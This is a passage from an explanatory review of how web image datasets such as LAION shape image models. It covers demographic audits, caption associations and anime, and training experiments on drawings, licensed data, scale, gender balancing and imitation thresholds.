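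Two people then labelled 648 pictures independently, so that the team could compare the software with human judgement. The usual measure for this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance, the classifier and the humans scored 0.638 on ethnicity, while the two humans scored 0.654 with each other. A better classifier would hardly help, because people disagree about who looks Latino, Middle Eastern or White. On gender, the classifier never labeled a man as a woman or a woman as a man, though it sometimes inferred gender from clothes when the body was mostly hidden.

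According to these labels, 42% of the people in LAION-400M are men and 35% are women, and the rest are unclear or share a box with someone of another gender. Among those with a clear label, about 55% are men, a modest skew relative to the world's population. Only 17% of the pictures with people show both men and women, so many captions are paired with only one gender in training.

The ethnicity labels are more lopsided and less complete. About 28% of all the boxes are labeled White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black. But more than half the boxes are labeled "unclear". Among the rest, at least 56% are White. The true share may be higher, since the classifier was more likely to label a White person "unclear" than a member of any other group. There are signs that it also does this to Black people, which would have the opposite effect. Girrbach and colleagues ran the same software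 on CC12M, an older web dataset of 12 million pairs, and found a similar mix with slightly more White people, so the pattern isn't unique to LAION.

The captions also mention some countries far more often than others relative to their populations. China came first with 1.78 million captions, followed by France (1.71 million), the United States (1.67 million) and India (1.59 million). France had about one caption for every 40 inhabitants, compared with one for every 900 in India. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia had few captions for their populations. The counts are rough because they include adjectives, such as "French" in "French bulldog." Some of China's captions may be about porcelain, which would help explain why only 24% of its pictures show a person, compared with 38% for India.

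### Age, expression and the choice of tool

Girrbach and colleagues didn't label age. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) estimated it in a smaller audit, *Unmasking LAION-5B*, which examined faces in the 2024 version of the dataset. They drew about a million links at random, half from the English part and half from the part in other languages, and ended up with 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels. They estimated age, gender and race twice, once with FairFace and once with DeepFace, both widely used tools.

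Both tools classified the faces as concentrated between the ages of 20 and 39, with more in their twenties according to FairFace and more in their thirties according to DeepFace. Age and gender were also related. Women were more common than expected among people under 30 according to FairFace, or under 40 according to DeepFace, and men were more common than expected above those ages. A model trained on such faces is therefore trained on fewer middle-aged and older women than the age or gender figures alone would suggest.

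Adding other languages to the dataset, at least in the way LAION did it, changed surprisingly little about who appears in the pictures. The non-English part had slightly more older people and slightly more racial variety than the English part, but an even larger majority of men.

For facial expressions the team used a third tool, Emo-AffectNet. Happy and neutral faces dominated, and fear, disgust and surprise were rare. To measure whether an expression goes with a gender, they used a score called Ducher's Z. For positive associations it is:

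Z = (share of faces with both traits − share expected by chance) / (largest possible share − share expected by chance)

The score for men and anger was 0.42, and for women and happiness 0.19. To get a sense of the scale, suppose that 60% of faces are male and 5% are angry. If the two were unrelated, 3% of all faces would be angry men, and the most there could be is 5%. A Z of 0.42 then means 3.84%, so about 77% of the angry faces would be male instead of 60%. (The 60% and 5% are illustrative.)

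Some of this link could come from the tool. Emo-AffectNet is right on only 66% of its test faces. It learned from faces that humans had labelled, and if those humans tended to see anger in men and happiness in women, the tool will label faces the same way. The narrow confidence intervals in the paper, such as 0.40 to 0.43 for men and anger, show only how much the score would vary with a different sample of faces, and don't account for bias in the tool.

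The gender figures show how much the choice of tool can matter.

| Audit and tool | What it labels | Men, among those labelled as men or women | White, among those with a race or ethnicity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and colleagues, own classifiers | 200 million people in LAION-400M | about 55% | at least 56% |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, FairFace | 79,902 faces in LAION-5B | 57–61% | 50–60% |
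| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, DeepFace | the same faces | over 70% | 50–60% |

FairFace and DeepFace classified the same faces, but their estimates of the share of men differed by about ten percentage points, so at least one must be wrong by several points. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues calculated a margin of error of half a point for their sample. The error from the tool is many times larger, and collecting more faces would not reduce it. On narrower questions, the tools can even disagree about whether a group is over- or underrepresented. DeepFace's labels gave fewer Black women than expected, and FairFace's gave slightly more.

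Such errors distort the measured shares of rare groups most. In a hypothetical dataset where 2% of people are Middle Eastern, a classifier might recognise 90% of them but also give that label to 3% of everyone else. The measured share would then be 4.7%, more than twice the true share, and most of the people counted would belong to other groups. This can happen even if the classifier scores well on a test set with equal numbers of people from each group, which is how Girrbach and colleagues tested their ethnicity classifier. White people are the largest group by a wide margin in all three rows of the table, so that finding is safe from this problem, but the errors could distort the exact share of, say, Latino people.

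Lost pictures are another source of doubt. Of the 1,004,277 links that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tried, only 464,161 still led to the original picture. Large shops and agencies may well keep pictures online longer than private blogs do, and nobody can check who was in the missing ones. The 2022 copy that Girrbach and colleagues used is missing far fewer pictures.

### What the captions connect with whom

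A count of people leaves out the company they keep in the captions, which is what a model learns from. Girrbach and colleagues took 63 words to do with crime, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "fraud", and found every picture whose alt text contained one. They then compared the people in those pictures with the people in the dataset as a whole:

change = (share of the group in pictures with crime words / share of the group in all pictures) − 1

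| Group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

In pictures with crime words, the share of men rises by 57%, from a little over half to roughly four in five. The share of Middle Eastern people triples, but they remain a small minority.

The people in these pictures are not necessarily criminals. A caption can mention a murder because the picture shows the victim, a detective, a lawyer or an actor. The word list is also too broad, since it includes "battery" and "warrant", which appear in captions about phones and guarantees. But a model often can't distinguish a suspect from a bystander. It learns which faces tend to appear with which words, and in this dataset "terrorist" and related words appear with Middle Eastern faces far more often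 than chance would predict.

The tone of the captions follows a similar pattern. The team scored it with VADER, a program that rates a text by its positive and negative words, and set aside neutral captions. Of the remaining captions, 33% were negative for pictures of men, 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people, the highest of any group. Classifiers trained on human examples gave the same ranking for men and women.

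A detector for hateful language gave higher hate scores to captions of pictures with women, and much of what it flagged was sexual material. The detector's training examples were about women and immigrants, so it is better at finding abuse of women than abuse of men. The average caption for a picture of a woman is still friendlier, but the worst captions are more often about women. An earlier audit by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, which Girrbach and colleagues cite, found hateful text more common in LAION's two-billion-pair English collection than in the smaller LAION-400M.

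### Anime and people who are drawn

Girrbach and colleagues also asked which subjects go with which people, and here anime appears by name. They had a vision-language model write a description of each of the 200 million people, because alt text usually describes a whole picture rather than one person in it. They turned each description into a list of numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the lists. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks such numbers down into a small set of recurring features. The team matched the features to 2,392 topic names from two standard catalogues and measured how strongly each topic went with each of 14 groups, one for each combination of gender and ethnicity. The measure was pointwise mutual information:

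PMI = log [ P(group and topic) / (P(group) × P(topic)) ]

It is zero if the topic is as common in the group as elsewhere, and positive if it is more common.

The top topic for both East Asian men and East Asian women was "anime & manga". "Comics", "comics & animation" and "animated films" were also in the top 20 for both. No other group had anime in its top 20. The scores, 1.56 for men and 1.29 for women, are hard to interpret because the team added them up over 20 different ways of grouping the topics. The ranking is more informative and should hold up under a fair amount of noise. It does contain some noise, such as "curling" and "volcanic eruption" near the top for Black women, and the programming language Java in first place for Southeast Asian men, presumably because of the island.

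The result could mean that the pictures are photographs of East Asian people in costumes, at fan conventions or beside posters, or that the software put boxes around drawn characters and labelled them East Asian. The second is quite likely to be at least part of the explanation. The team found training examples for "East Asian" by searching for captions with words such as "Japan" and "Japanese", which are common on anime. Drawn faces often lack the features people use to judge ethnicity in photographs, so the style itself would be the most useful clue. A classifier trained on such examples could learn to associate large eyes and flat colours with the label "East Asian".

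The published accuracy figures don't separate drawn people from photographed ones, so they don't show how accurate the labels are on drawings. A human who checked 200 pictures found that 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, but a drawn character could be counted as a person or not. The accuracy of gender labels on drawings is also unclear. A cartoon woman may have longer lashes and a smaller waist than any real woman, which makes her easy to classify, but it's hard to say how a cartoon animal in a dress should be labeled. Face tools such as FairFace are probably no more reliable on drawings, since they also learned mainly from photographs.

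If many of the boxes do contain drawings, the dataset's share of East Asian people overstates how many of them appear in photographs, which a model needs to make a realistic picture of a Korean grandmother. Whichever explanation is right, pictures that the software associates with East Asian people involve anime more often than pictures of anyone else do. This imbalance could lead a model to produce a drawing when asked for a "Japanese girl" but a photorealistic image when asked for a "Swedish girl".

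Predicting this properly would require the share of anime among pictures whose alt text contains "Japanese girl", since the models were not trained on the descriptions that Girrbach and colleagues generated. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' style classifiers and Girrbach and colleagues' bounding boxes both cover LAION-400M, so a researcher with access to both could count how many of the people labelled East Asian are drawings and check which words their captions use.

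## Experiments that change the mix of training images

Researchers test how training images affect a model by training models that differ only in those images and comparing the results, because counting the images can't show their effect. This is expensive, so most such experiments use models much smaller than current products, and several test recognition rather than generation. They are still the strongest evidence of cause because the researchers control what goes into the data.

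### CLIP without drawings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran such a test with the LAION pictures that they had sorted by style. They trained one CLIP model on only the 57 million pictures that their strict classifier had marked as natural and, for comparison, another on 57 million chosen at random from the same dataset. In two further runs, they replaced some of the natural images with renditions, 13 million in one run and 16 million in the other. They then tested each model on naming the objects in twelve collections, five of photographs and seven of paintings, sketches, clip art and similar pictures.

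| Training pictures (57 million in each run) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million swapped for renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 16 million swapped for renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing drawings from CLIP's training data cut its accuracy on drawings by almost half but barely reduced its accuracy on photographs. Swapping in 13 million renditions restored its accuracy on drawings.

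The swap is better evidence of the renditions' effect than the comparison with the random sample. The natural-only model was trained without ambiguous pictures or renditions, and the absence of either could have lowered its performance. The models with swapped pictures also had no ambiguous pictures, but their performance recovered, so the renditions alone must have made the difference.

The true loss is somewhat larger than the table shows, because the test collections include some natural images. The team checked 1,000 pictures from DomainNet-Painting by hand and found 101 natural images, which a model trained on photographs can recognise without having learned anything about paintings. On cleaned versions of the tests, the natural-only model scored 17.8% on renditions and the random-sample model 39.6%.

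Even 17.8% is far above chance, because the tests have between about 200 and 1,000 categories and guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Models evidently learn something about drawings from photographs, as people who believe in recombination would expect, but adding more photographs didn't close the gap. The team repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, and on most of the cleaned rendition tests the natural-only model stayed at around 40% of the other model's accuracy.

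One weakness is that the team didn't control which objects appear in each training set. If most dragons on the web are drawings, for example, removing the drawings also removes most of the dragons. This probably explains little of the result, since several rendition tests use the same everyday categories as the photograph tests, and accuracy on the photograph tests held up.

### How many drawings are best?

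Mayilvahanan and colleagues also looked for the training mix that gives the highest accuracy on photographs and renditions together, with equal weight on both. The main text puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but the caption of the accompanying figure puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. One of these ranges was probably written backwards. The accuracies in the table don't settle which is right, because they cover only ratios of about 1:3.4 and 1:2.6, and the slightly better overall result at 1:2.6 fits both versions.

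The discrepancy matters for judging whether the web's mix suits a model that should recognise both kinds of picture. LAION's own ratio is about 1:4.4 according to the team's classifiers at their default setting, and about 1:2.4 in the 13,000 hand-labelled pictures used to train those classifiers. The web's mix is close to ideal if the main text is right, but has far too few drawings if the caption is right. Either way, the results show no sign that drawings harm the recognition of photographs, which stayed at about 37% even when renditions made up 28% of the data.

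In another set of runs, the team kept the number of natural images fixed and added more and more renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. So models can learn much of what they need from photographs and then use a fairly small number of drawings to learn the rest. An experiment with a generator shows a more extreme form of the same pattern.

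### A generator that had seen almost no art

Drawing something is harder than recognising a drawing of it, so the CLIP results don't establish what a generator can do. Ren and colleagues trained a generator, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on photographs alone. They started with the photographs in SA-1B, using captions written by software. They removed every picture whose caption contained a word such as "painting", "logo" or "cubism", and then every picture that CLIP scored as too similar to such words, which left 9.11 million.

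Some art remained after the filtering. One member of the team looked at 10,000 of the remaining pictures and found art in 71, or about 0.7%. These were mostly sculptures (38), logos (12) and installations (12). Only five were drawings, prints or digital art, and none were paintings. If that sample is typical, the training set includes around 65,000 pictures containing art, but only a few thousand drawings and prints.

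Information about art could also have entered the model through its text encoder. CLIP was trained on many paintings, so its encoding of "Van Gogh" carries information about how his paintings look. The team therefore used BERT, an older language model trained only on text, and trained the rest of the system from scratch. Apart from the encoder, the design follows Stable Diffusion 1.4.

To check that Blank Canvas Diffusion had learned nothing about painting, the team used textual inversion, which leaves a model unchanged and searches for an invented word whose encoding makes the model reproduce a set of example pictures. If a model can already imitate Van Gogh's style, the search should find a word that produces it. The search succeeded with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed with Blank Canvas Diffusion. Failure with one painter doesn't prove that the model learned nothing about painting, but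 textual inversion is a tougher test than prompting the model with "oil painting".

### Adding a few paintings

The team then taught the model 17 artists, one at a time, from between 9 and 50 paintings each (22 on average). They did this with an adapter, a small set of added weights that can change a trained model's style while its original weights stay fixed. Training minimised this error:

error = ‖ε − ε̂′(x, t, c\*)‖² + 50 · ‖ε̂′(x, t, c) − ε̂(x, t, c)‖²

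Here ε̂ is the original model's prediction of the noise and ε̂′ is the prediction with the adapter. The caption c describes what the painting shows, and c\* is the same caption followed by "in the style of V\* art", where V\* stands for a made-up word. The first half of the formula trains the adapter to paint when the phrase is present. The second half penalises any change the adapter makes when the phrase is absent, so that the style is tied to the phrase and not to, say, every request for a field. In a test where the adapter repainted existing pictures, leaving out the second half cut the style score from 0.29 to 0.14.

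The style score comes from a network that compares the styles of two pictures, and a higher score means a closer match. When creating new pictures, Blank Canvas Diffusion with an adapter scored 0.34 across the 17 artists, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.22. In a study with 42 participants, 76.2% preferred the adapter's pictures to Stable Diffusion's as a match for the artist's style. This comparison favors the adapter, though, because it was trained on a hand-picked set of the artist's paintings, while Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name in the prompt.

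Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on art, beat Blank Canvas Diffusion once it was also given an example to copy. StyleAligned copies the style of a single reference picture without further training. Stable Diffusion 1.4 with StyleAligned scored 0.47, and participants chose the Blank Canvas pictures over its pictures only 31.5% of the time. Blank Canvas Diffusion with StyleAligned scored only 0.22. A smaller comparison with five artists, which included a similar method called StyleID, shows the pattern more fully.

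| Source of the style | Blank Canvas Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on about 15 paintings | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned, one reference picture | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID, one reference picture | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Methods that rely only on what a model has already learned do badly on a model trained without art, but training that model on a few paintings works well. The adapter's low score on Stable Diffusion is odd and inconsistent with the participants' ratings. In the repainting task, which is the fairest comparison in the paper, they rated the adapter about equally on the two models. This suggests that hundreds of millions of extra pictures add little for someone who has a dozen or more examples and is willing to train on them.

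The painter Alan Kenny let the team train an adapter on 11 works and then looked at the results. Kenny recognised the style and expected others to as well, but found the compositions weak. This fits the idea that the adapter learns colours, outlines and shading, while the layout comes from the photographs. The team also used an approximate method to trace which training pictures had most influenced an image in the style of the pop artist Roy Lichtenstein, and the top matches were photographs.

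Together with the CLIP experiment, this shows fairly clearly that a model trained only on photographs can't recombine lines, flat surfaces and bright colours into a missing style on request, however well it has learned them. But a few examples are enough to teach it how, because it already has most of the parts. Leaving a style out of the training data therefore changes what a model produces by default much more than what users can make it produce.

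It is less certain how far this extends to anime. The 17 artists include Lichtenstein, who painted in the style of comics, and the Japanese printmaker Hokusai, but no anime artists. An anime adapter would also have to learn proportions that no photographed face has, whereas many paintings roughly keep their subject's proportions.

### Openly licensed pictures only

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) changed the source of the training pictures to avoid copyright problems, whereas Blank Canvas Diffusion was an experiment on art. They collected about 67 million Flickr pictures released under Creative Commons licences that permit adaptation. About 26 million of these also allow commercial use. Only 31% had alt text, so the team used a model called BLIP-2 to write the captions.

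Although they were trained on less than 3% as many pictures as LAION's English collection contains, the resulting generators weren't much worse overall than Stable Diffusion 2, the successor to the model discussed so far. Human raters preferred the smaller CommonCanvas models in 37% and 38% of comparisons. The difference between the largest model and Stable Diffusion 2 wasn't statistically significant. But the largest model's network is about three times the size of Stable Diffusion 2's, so this result doesn't mean that the two collections are equally good.

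CommonCanvas did worse on faces, paintings and some kinds of photograph. The team also trained a model on 90 million LAION pictures with BLIP-2 captions, and that model also did worse on the same tests. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from the software-written captions, or from their mismatch with the web-style captions in those tests, rather than from the pictures.

The captions also help explain why CommonCanvas was worse at drawing famous characters. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and a model trained on that caption can't learn the name from it. When asked for Elsa from the film *Frozen*, Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognisable Elsa, but a small CommonCanvas model didn't. The CommonCanvas model was also worse at drawing celebrities. When prompts hinted at a character without naming one, such as "ice princess", its pictures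 resembled the character less than Stable Diffusion 2's did, though some were still close. Gokaslan and colleagues showed selected examples and gave no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, found that a larger CommonCanvas model can draw SpongeBob when prompted with his name. They present this as a model reproducing something absent from its training data, which would seriously undermine the argument so far, but their own figures include pictures from the dataset that show SpongeBob and other characters. An openly licensed photograph can still show somebody in a costume or a toy on a shelf. The text encoder may also have contributed, because CommonCanvas, unlike Blank Canvas Diffusion, used one trained on LAION's pictures and captions. The example therefore shows how hard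 it is to keep a popular character out of a model, and isn't evidence that a model can draw a character that was absent from its training.

### More pictures in the same proportions

The number of pictures a dataset has of something is easy to confuse with the share of the total they make up. Random samples of different sizes separate the two, because the counts change while the shares stay the same.

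Gokaslan and colleagues trained image generators on random samples of 1 million, 10 million, 90 million and 1.1 billion pictures from LAION. Standard quality scores were about the same for all but the smallest sample. However, the scores were based on ordinary scenes, so they can't show whether a model can't produce something rare. A subject with 1,000 pictures in the largest sample would have about nine in the 10-million sample.

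*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of less common subjects. The Google DeepMind team gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, about ten times as many as in the largest earlier collections. They trained recognition models similar to CLIP on the full set and on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. In all the main comparisons, the models received the same amount of training, so a model with 10 billion pairs saw each one ten times, while a model with 100 billion saw each one once.

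On the usual benchmarks, which mostly show Western scenes and objects, the extra 90 billion pairs made no significant difference. They helped much more with pictures from the rest of the world. One test asked the model which country a photograph came from, using Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes across many countries and income levels. A mid-sized model got 35.9% right after training on 10 billion pairs and 41.7% after training on 100 billion. Performance also improved more for languages that are rare on the web than for common ones. Telugu, for example, makes up only 0.036% of the pairs, or about 3.6 million in the sample of 10 billion and 36 million in the full set.

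The extra data had no such effect on gender. When the largest model had to label random pictures as "male" or "female", it chose "male" for 85.0% of them after training on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion. Its associations between gender and occupations, such as secretary or manager, didn't weaken either. This is what one would expect if a model's ability to recognise something depends on how many examples it has seen, while its default assumptions depend on each kind's share of the data.

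Wang and colleagues also report that more data narrowed the gaps in accuracy between rich and poor homes and between regions of the world. Their figures support this better for regions than for income. When the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes on Dollar Street shrank by 0.9 points for the smallest and largest of three models but grew by 0.6 points for the middle one. All three gaps remained around 30 points.

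### Changing the proportions

If the mix of training data determines a model's defaults, changing the mix should change them. Wang and colleagues tested this by raising seven languages, including Swahili, Hindi and Maori, from a combined 0.8% of their data to 1% each. They did so by using each language's image-text pairs more often, which for Maori meant about a thousandfold increase. The models got much better at these languages and did better on tests of cultural diversity, but got slightly worse at the common languages.

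In another experiment, the same team compared 5 billion English pairs that had passed a CLIP filter with 5 billion chosen at random. The filtered data gave better results on the Western benchmarks but worse results on cultural diversity. Filtering can therefore remove some of the benefit of a larger crawl.

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough experiment on gender in *CLIP the Bias*. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. They rebalanced the data so that men and women appeared equally often and neither was associated with particular occupations. In some runs they switched between the original and the balanced data partway through training to see how quickly a model picks up or loses a skew.

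Balancing the training data helped, but its timing mattered mainly for one of the two kinds of skew. A model's general tendency to associate unrelated pictures with "man" rather than "woman" depended on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Stereotypes about occupations changed slowly, in proportion to the total time spent on balanced data, and it made little difference whether that time came early or late. A short final round of training on balanced pictures can therefore reduce the general tendency but does little to correct the stereotypes.

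Stereotypes are hard to remove partly because models can learn them indirectly. A dataset may show equal numbers of male and female pilots, but if cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears mostly with men, the model can still connect pilots with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried removing these indirect links as well. This reduced the general tendency further but made the occupational stereotypes worse, probably because the balancing method couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once. They conclude that balancing data is useful but not enough to make a model fair.

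If the same holds for styles, then adding a few million assorted photographs to a dataset would make a generator less likely to produce drawings in general, but would have little effect on prompts like "girl with a sword". Changing the output for that prompt would require photographs of girls with swords. No one has tested this directly, and results from CLIP may not apply to generators.

A small experiment shows that a generator trained on balanced pictures can still produce skewed results. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) trained a diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 pictures with equal numbers of men and women among both the nurses and the philosophers, but gave it text encodings that were already skewed. In its output, 59.6% of nurses were women and 55.4% of philosophers were men. These pictures were only 64 pixels wide and sometimes had no recognisable person in them, and the training images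 came from Stable Diffusion. The 5-point skew for philosophers could easily be an error in labelling such pictures. The result for nurses is more convincing, and it supports the theory that the text encoder can introduce a skew of its own.

As with adapters, a few well-chosen pictures can shift a default that an existing generator learned from millions of others. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) used about 50 reference pictures to make Stable Diffusion produce male nurses for the prompt "nurse", which had previously produced only women. The evidence is a handful of sample images, so it isn't clear how even the new split was.

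An image model can also exaggerate a skew in its training data. Roos and colleagues cite an experiment in which a diffusion model was trained on Waterbirds, a dataset where the type of bird usually matches the background. According to human annotators, the model exaggerated that match. Roos and colleagues' own results suggest that the settings used to generate the images could account for some of the exaggeration.

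### From small experiments to current models

The CLIP model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used is one of the smaller standard versions, and Blank Canvas Diffusion copies a design from 2022. Larger models might learn more from photographs alone, but the gap on drawings stayed nearly constant as the CLIP training set grew fourteenfold to 57 million pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which training data affected this kind of robustness much more than model type did. Still, 57 million pictures is only about a hundredth of LAION-5B, and the trend could change between those sizes.

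Recent developers also choose their mix more deliberately. *i1* (2026), which presents an open text-to-image model, compares different proportions of 12 public datasets: seven of real images, three of AI-generated images and two of pictures containing text. Giving every dataset equal weight worked well. This makes a quarter of the training examples AI-generated and a sixth pictures containing text, whatever the proportions on the web. The experiments aimed to improve the model's pictures in general, not to achieve a particular balance of styles or people.

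AI-generated pictures also skew training data. For *MONET* (2026), another open dataset, researchers trained six diffusion models on mixtures of real pictures and pictures made by a small FLUX.2 model, from 0% to 100% synthetic. Adding synthetic pictures improved how well the output matched the prompt. But when all the training pictures were synthetic, a measure of how much the outputs differ from one another fell from 0.59 to 0.47. A model trained on another model's output seems to inherit that model's narrower range, which matters for any developer who crawls today's web without separating out AI-generated images.

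Both projects also used captions generated by software, which can mention a style that people would leave out, as BLIP-2 did for Snoopy. This should weaken the link between drawings and prompts that don't mention a style, so newer models may produce unrequested cartoons less often even if their training data contain just as many cartoons.

None of these experiments varied the share of anime in a generator's training data and counted how often anime appeared for prompts that didn't mention a style. The closest is Kim and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits. A well-funded university group could run a version with anime. Training Blank Canvas Diffusion took about 11,400 hours on A100 chips, so training five such models with different shares of anime would take about 57,000 hours. Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone took roughly 150,000.

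## Comparing counts in the data with what models produce

Training a new model for every question is expensive, so several teams have studied models that already exist. A web dataset holds thousands of subjects, some with ten pictures and some with a million. Researchers can count the pictures of each subject, ask a trained model to recognise or draw it, and see whether the results vary with the counts. This method covers far more subjects than a training experiment can, and it works on the Stable Diffusion models that people use. But researchers don't control the counts, and subjects with many pictures usually differ from those with few in other ways.

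### More pictures, smaller gains

Udandarao and colleagues took their 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests. A concept could be a category in a recognition test, such as a species of fish, or a noun in a prompt for testing generators. They searched the captions for each concept's name, used a tagging model to look for the concept in the pictures, and counted only the image-caption pairs in which both methods found it. They measured how well 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators handled the concepts.

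Performance rose in a roughly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training pairs)

Each tenfold increase in pictures therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy of two CLIP models with different designs. One was trained on CC-3M, a web dataset of about 3 million pairs, and the other on LAION-400M.

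| Training pairs that show the concept | Model trained on CC-3M | Model trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 47.4% |
| 1–10 | 13.9% | 46.4% |
| 10–100 | 20.2% | 50.5% |
| 100–1,000 | 32.9% | 56.0% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 44.3% | 65.0% |

If a concept with 50 pictures in CC-3M follows the trend, adding 450 pictures would raise the model's accuracy on it by about 13 points. Raising it another 11 points would take 4,500 more pictures.

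The LAION-400M model fits the line less well. It recognised concepts with a count of zero 47% of the time, slightly more often than concepts with a few pictures, and its gains grow towards the bottom of the table. A count of zero doesn't prove that the model never saw the concept, because the tagging model accepted only confident matches and missed some pictures. The model may also have recognised a rare finch from what it had learned about other finches. The table doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which leaves some doubt about the paper's claim that models succeed on supposedly new concepts largely because they saw them in training.

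To check whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures, the team tested a model trained without the 50 million LAION pictures most similar to a standard test set. Its accuracy fell, but the trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million AI-generated pictures with a different mix of concepts. In the smaller datasets, accuracy dipped for some of the most common concepts. Many of these have names with several meanings, such as "watch" and "fly", or cover a wide range of things.

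The evidence on image generators is weaker. The paper mainly measures their output with an aesthetic score, so an attractive picture of the wrong bird can score well. The team also used CLIP scores, but CLIP is worse at recognising rare concepts, so it may underrate a good picture of one. Human ratings from an existing benchmark showed no consistent trend.

The team therefore ran a small study of faces. They counted people's names in the captions of LAION's aesthetic subset, chose 360 people across the range of counts, and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate a "headshot" of each. Six volunteers, all colleagues of one of the researchers, compared the results with real photographs and scored each as accurate (1), somewhat accurate (0.5) or inaccurate (0). The average score again rose with the logarithm of the count. These scores are better evidence than the aesthetic scores because they test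 whether the model drew the right person.

Another test used neither CLIP nor human raters. Three models generated images of 25 very rare concepts and 25 more common ones, and software matched each image to the most similar real picture in a collection. The matched picture showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the rare concepts than for the more common ones. The concepts the models got wrong included the ocarina (a small wind instrument) and the chuck-will's-widow (a bird).

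If the formula is roughly right, the web's mix of pictures is an inefficient way to teach a model about many subjects. Adding 10,000 pictures of a superhero who already has 100,000 would raise performance on that superhero by 0.04 × b. Spreading the same 10,000 pictures evenly over 100 subjects that already have 100 pictures each would raise performance on each subject by 0.3 × b.

### When Stable Diffusion begins to imitate

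Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, asked how many training pictures a model needs before it can imitate a particular face or an artist's style. They define imitation as producing a recognisable version of the person or style from new prompts, whether or not the model copies a training picture.

The direct method would be to train many models with different numbers of pictures of the same person and find the smallest number that lets a model produce a recognizable likeness. The team estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single person with 100,000 pictures, so they instead compared different people within one trained model. If the model produces recognizable likenesses of people with 500 pictures but not of people with 200, the threshold is presumably between those two numbers.

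They chose 400 names for each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For each name, they found the captions that mention it, downloaded up to 100,000 of the pictures, and checked them against reference images using a network that compares faces or styles. On average, only about 60% of the pictures showed the person or style named in the caption. They then generated 1,000 pictures for each name and measured their average similarity to the training pictures, which they call the imitation score.

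Finally, they sorted the names by number of training pictures and ran a change-detection algorithm, a tool also used to spot shifts in stock prices. In its simplest form, such an algorithm tries every position in the list and picks the one that minimises this sum:

Σ (score − average score before the position)² + Σ (score − average score after the position)²

The first sum runs over the names before the position and the second over the rest. The estimated threshold is the number of pictures at the chosen position.

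| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The paper summarises these figures as 200 to 600 images, although three of the eight are below 200. All eight are tiny fractions of the data. For example, 364 images make up about one in 6 million of LAION's English image-text pairs.

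People mostly agreed with the software. Fifteen participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of whom were above the threshold. Their judgement of whether the likeness was good matched the threshold's prediction for 82.5% of the celebrities. An art expert who rated 20 styles agreed with the prediction for 95% of them.

### What the threshold assumes

Comparing different people instead of different models works only if people with equal counts are interchangeable. Verma and colleagues also assume that nothing else affects both the count and the imitation score, and that the model learns the same amount from every picture of a person.

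To test whether people are interchangeable, the researchers compared names whose counts differed by less than ten and found an average difference in score close to zero. This test is weak because they evidently kept the signs of the differences, as some of the reported averages are negative, so large positive and negative differences can cancel out.

The team's outliers suggest that the same number of pictures can give different results for different people. Cacee Cobb has 706 pictures in the data, well above the celebrity threshold, but Stable Diffusion draws her badly. She appears alone in only six of them, so the model had little evidence of which face went with her name. Politicians with fewer than 1,000 pictures appear alone about twice as often as comparable celebrities, and the team gives this as the reason for the politicians' lower threshold. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to be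 an exception in the other direction, with a good likeness from only 172 pictures, but the team then found 12,177 more under the spelling "Thandie".

The counts also leave out pictures whose captions don't name the person. The team looked for ten very famous people in 100,000 random LAION pictures and found 120 matching faces, but captions named only six of them. The team considers the omission harmless because even the most frequently missed person, Abraham Lincoln, was in just 0.05% of the pictures, but it still excludes 95% of the matching faces. This probably matters less than the percentage suggests, since a model learns little from an unnamed face about what to draw when a user types the name.

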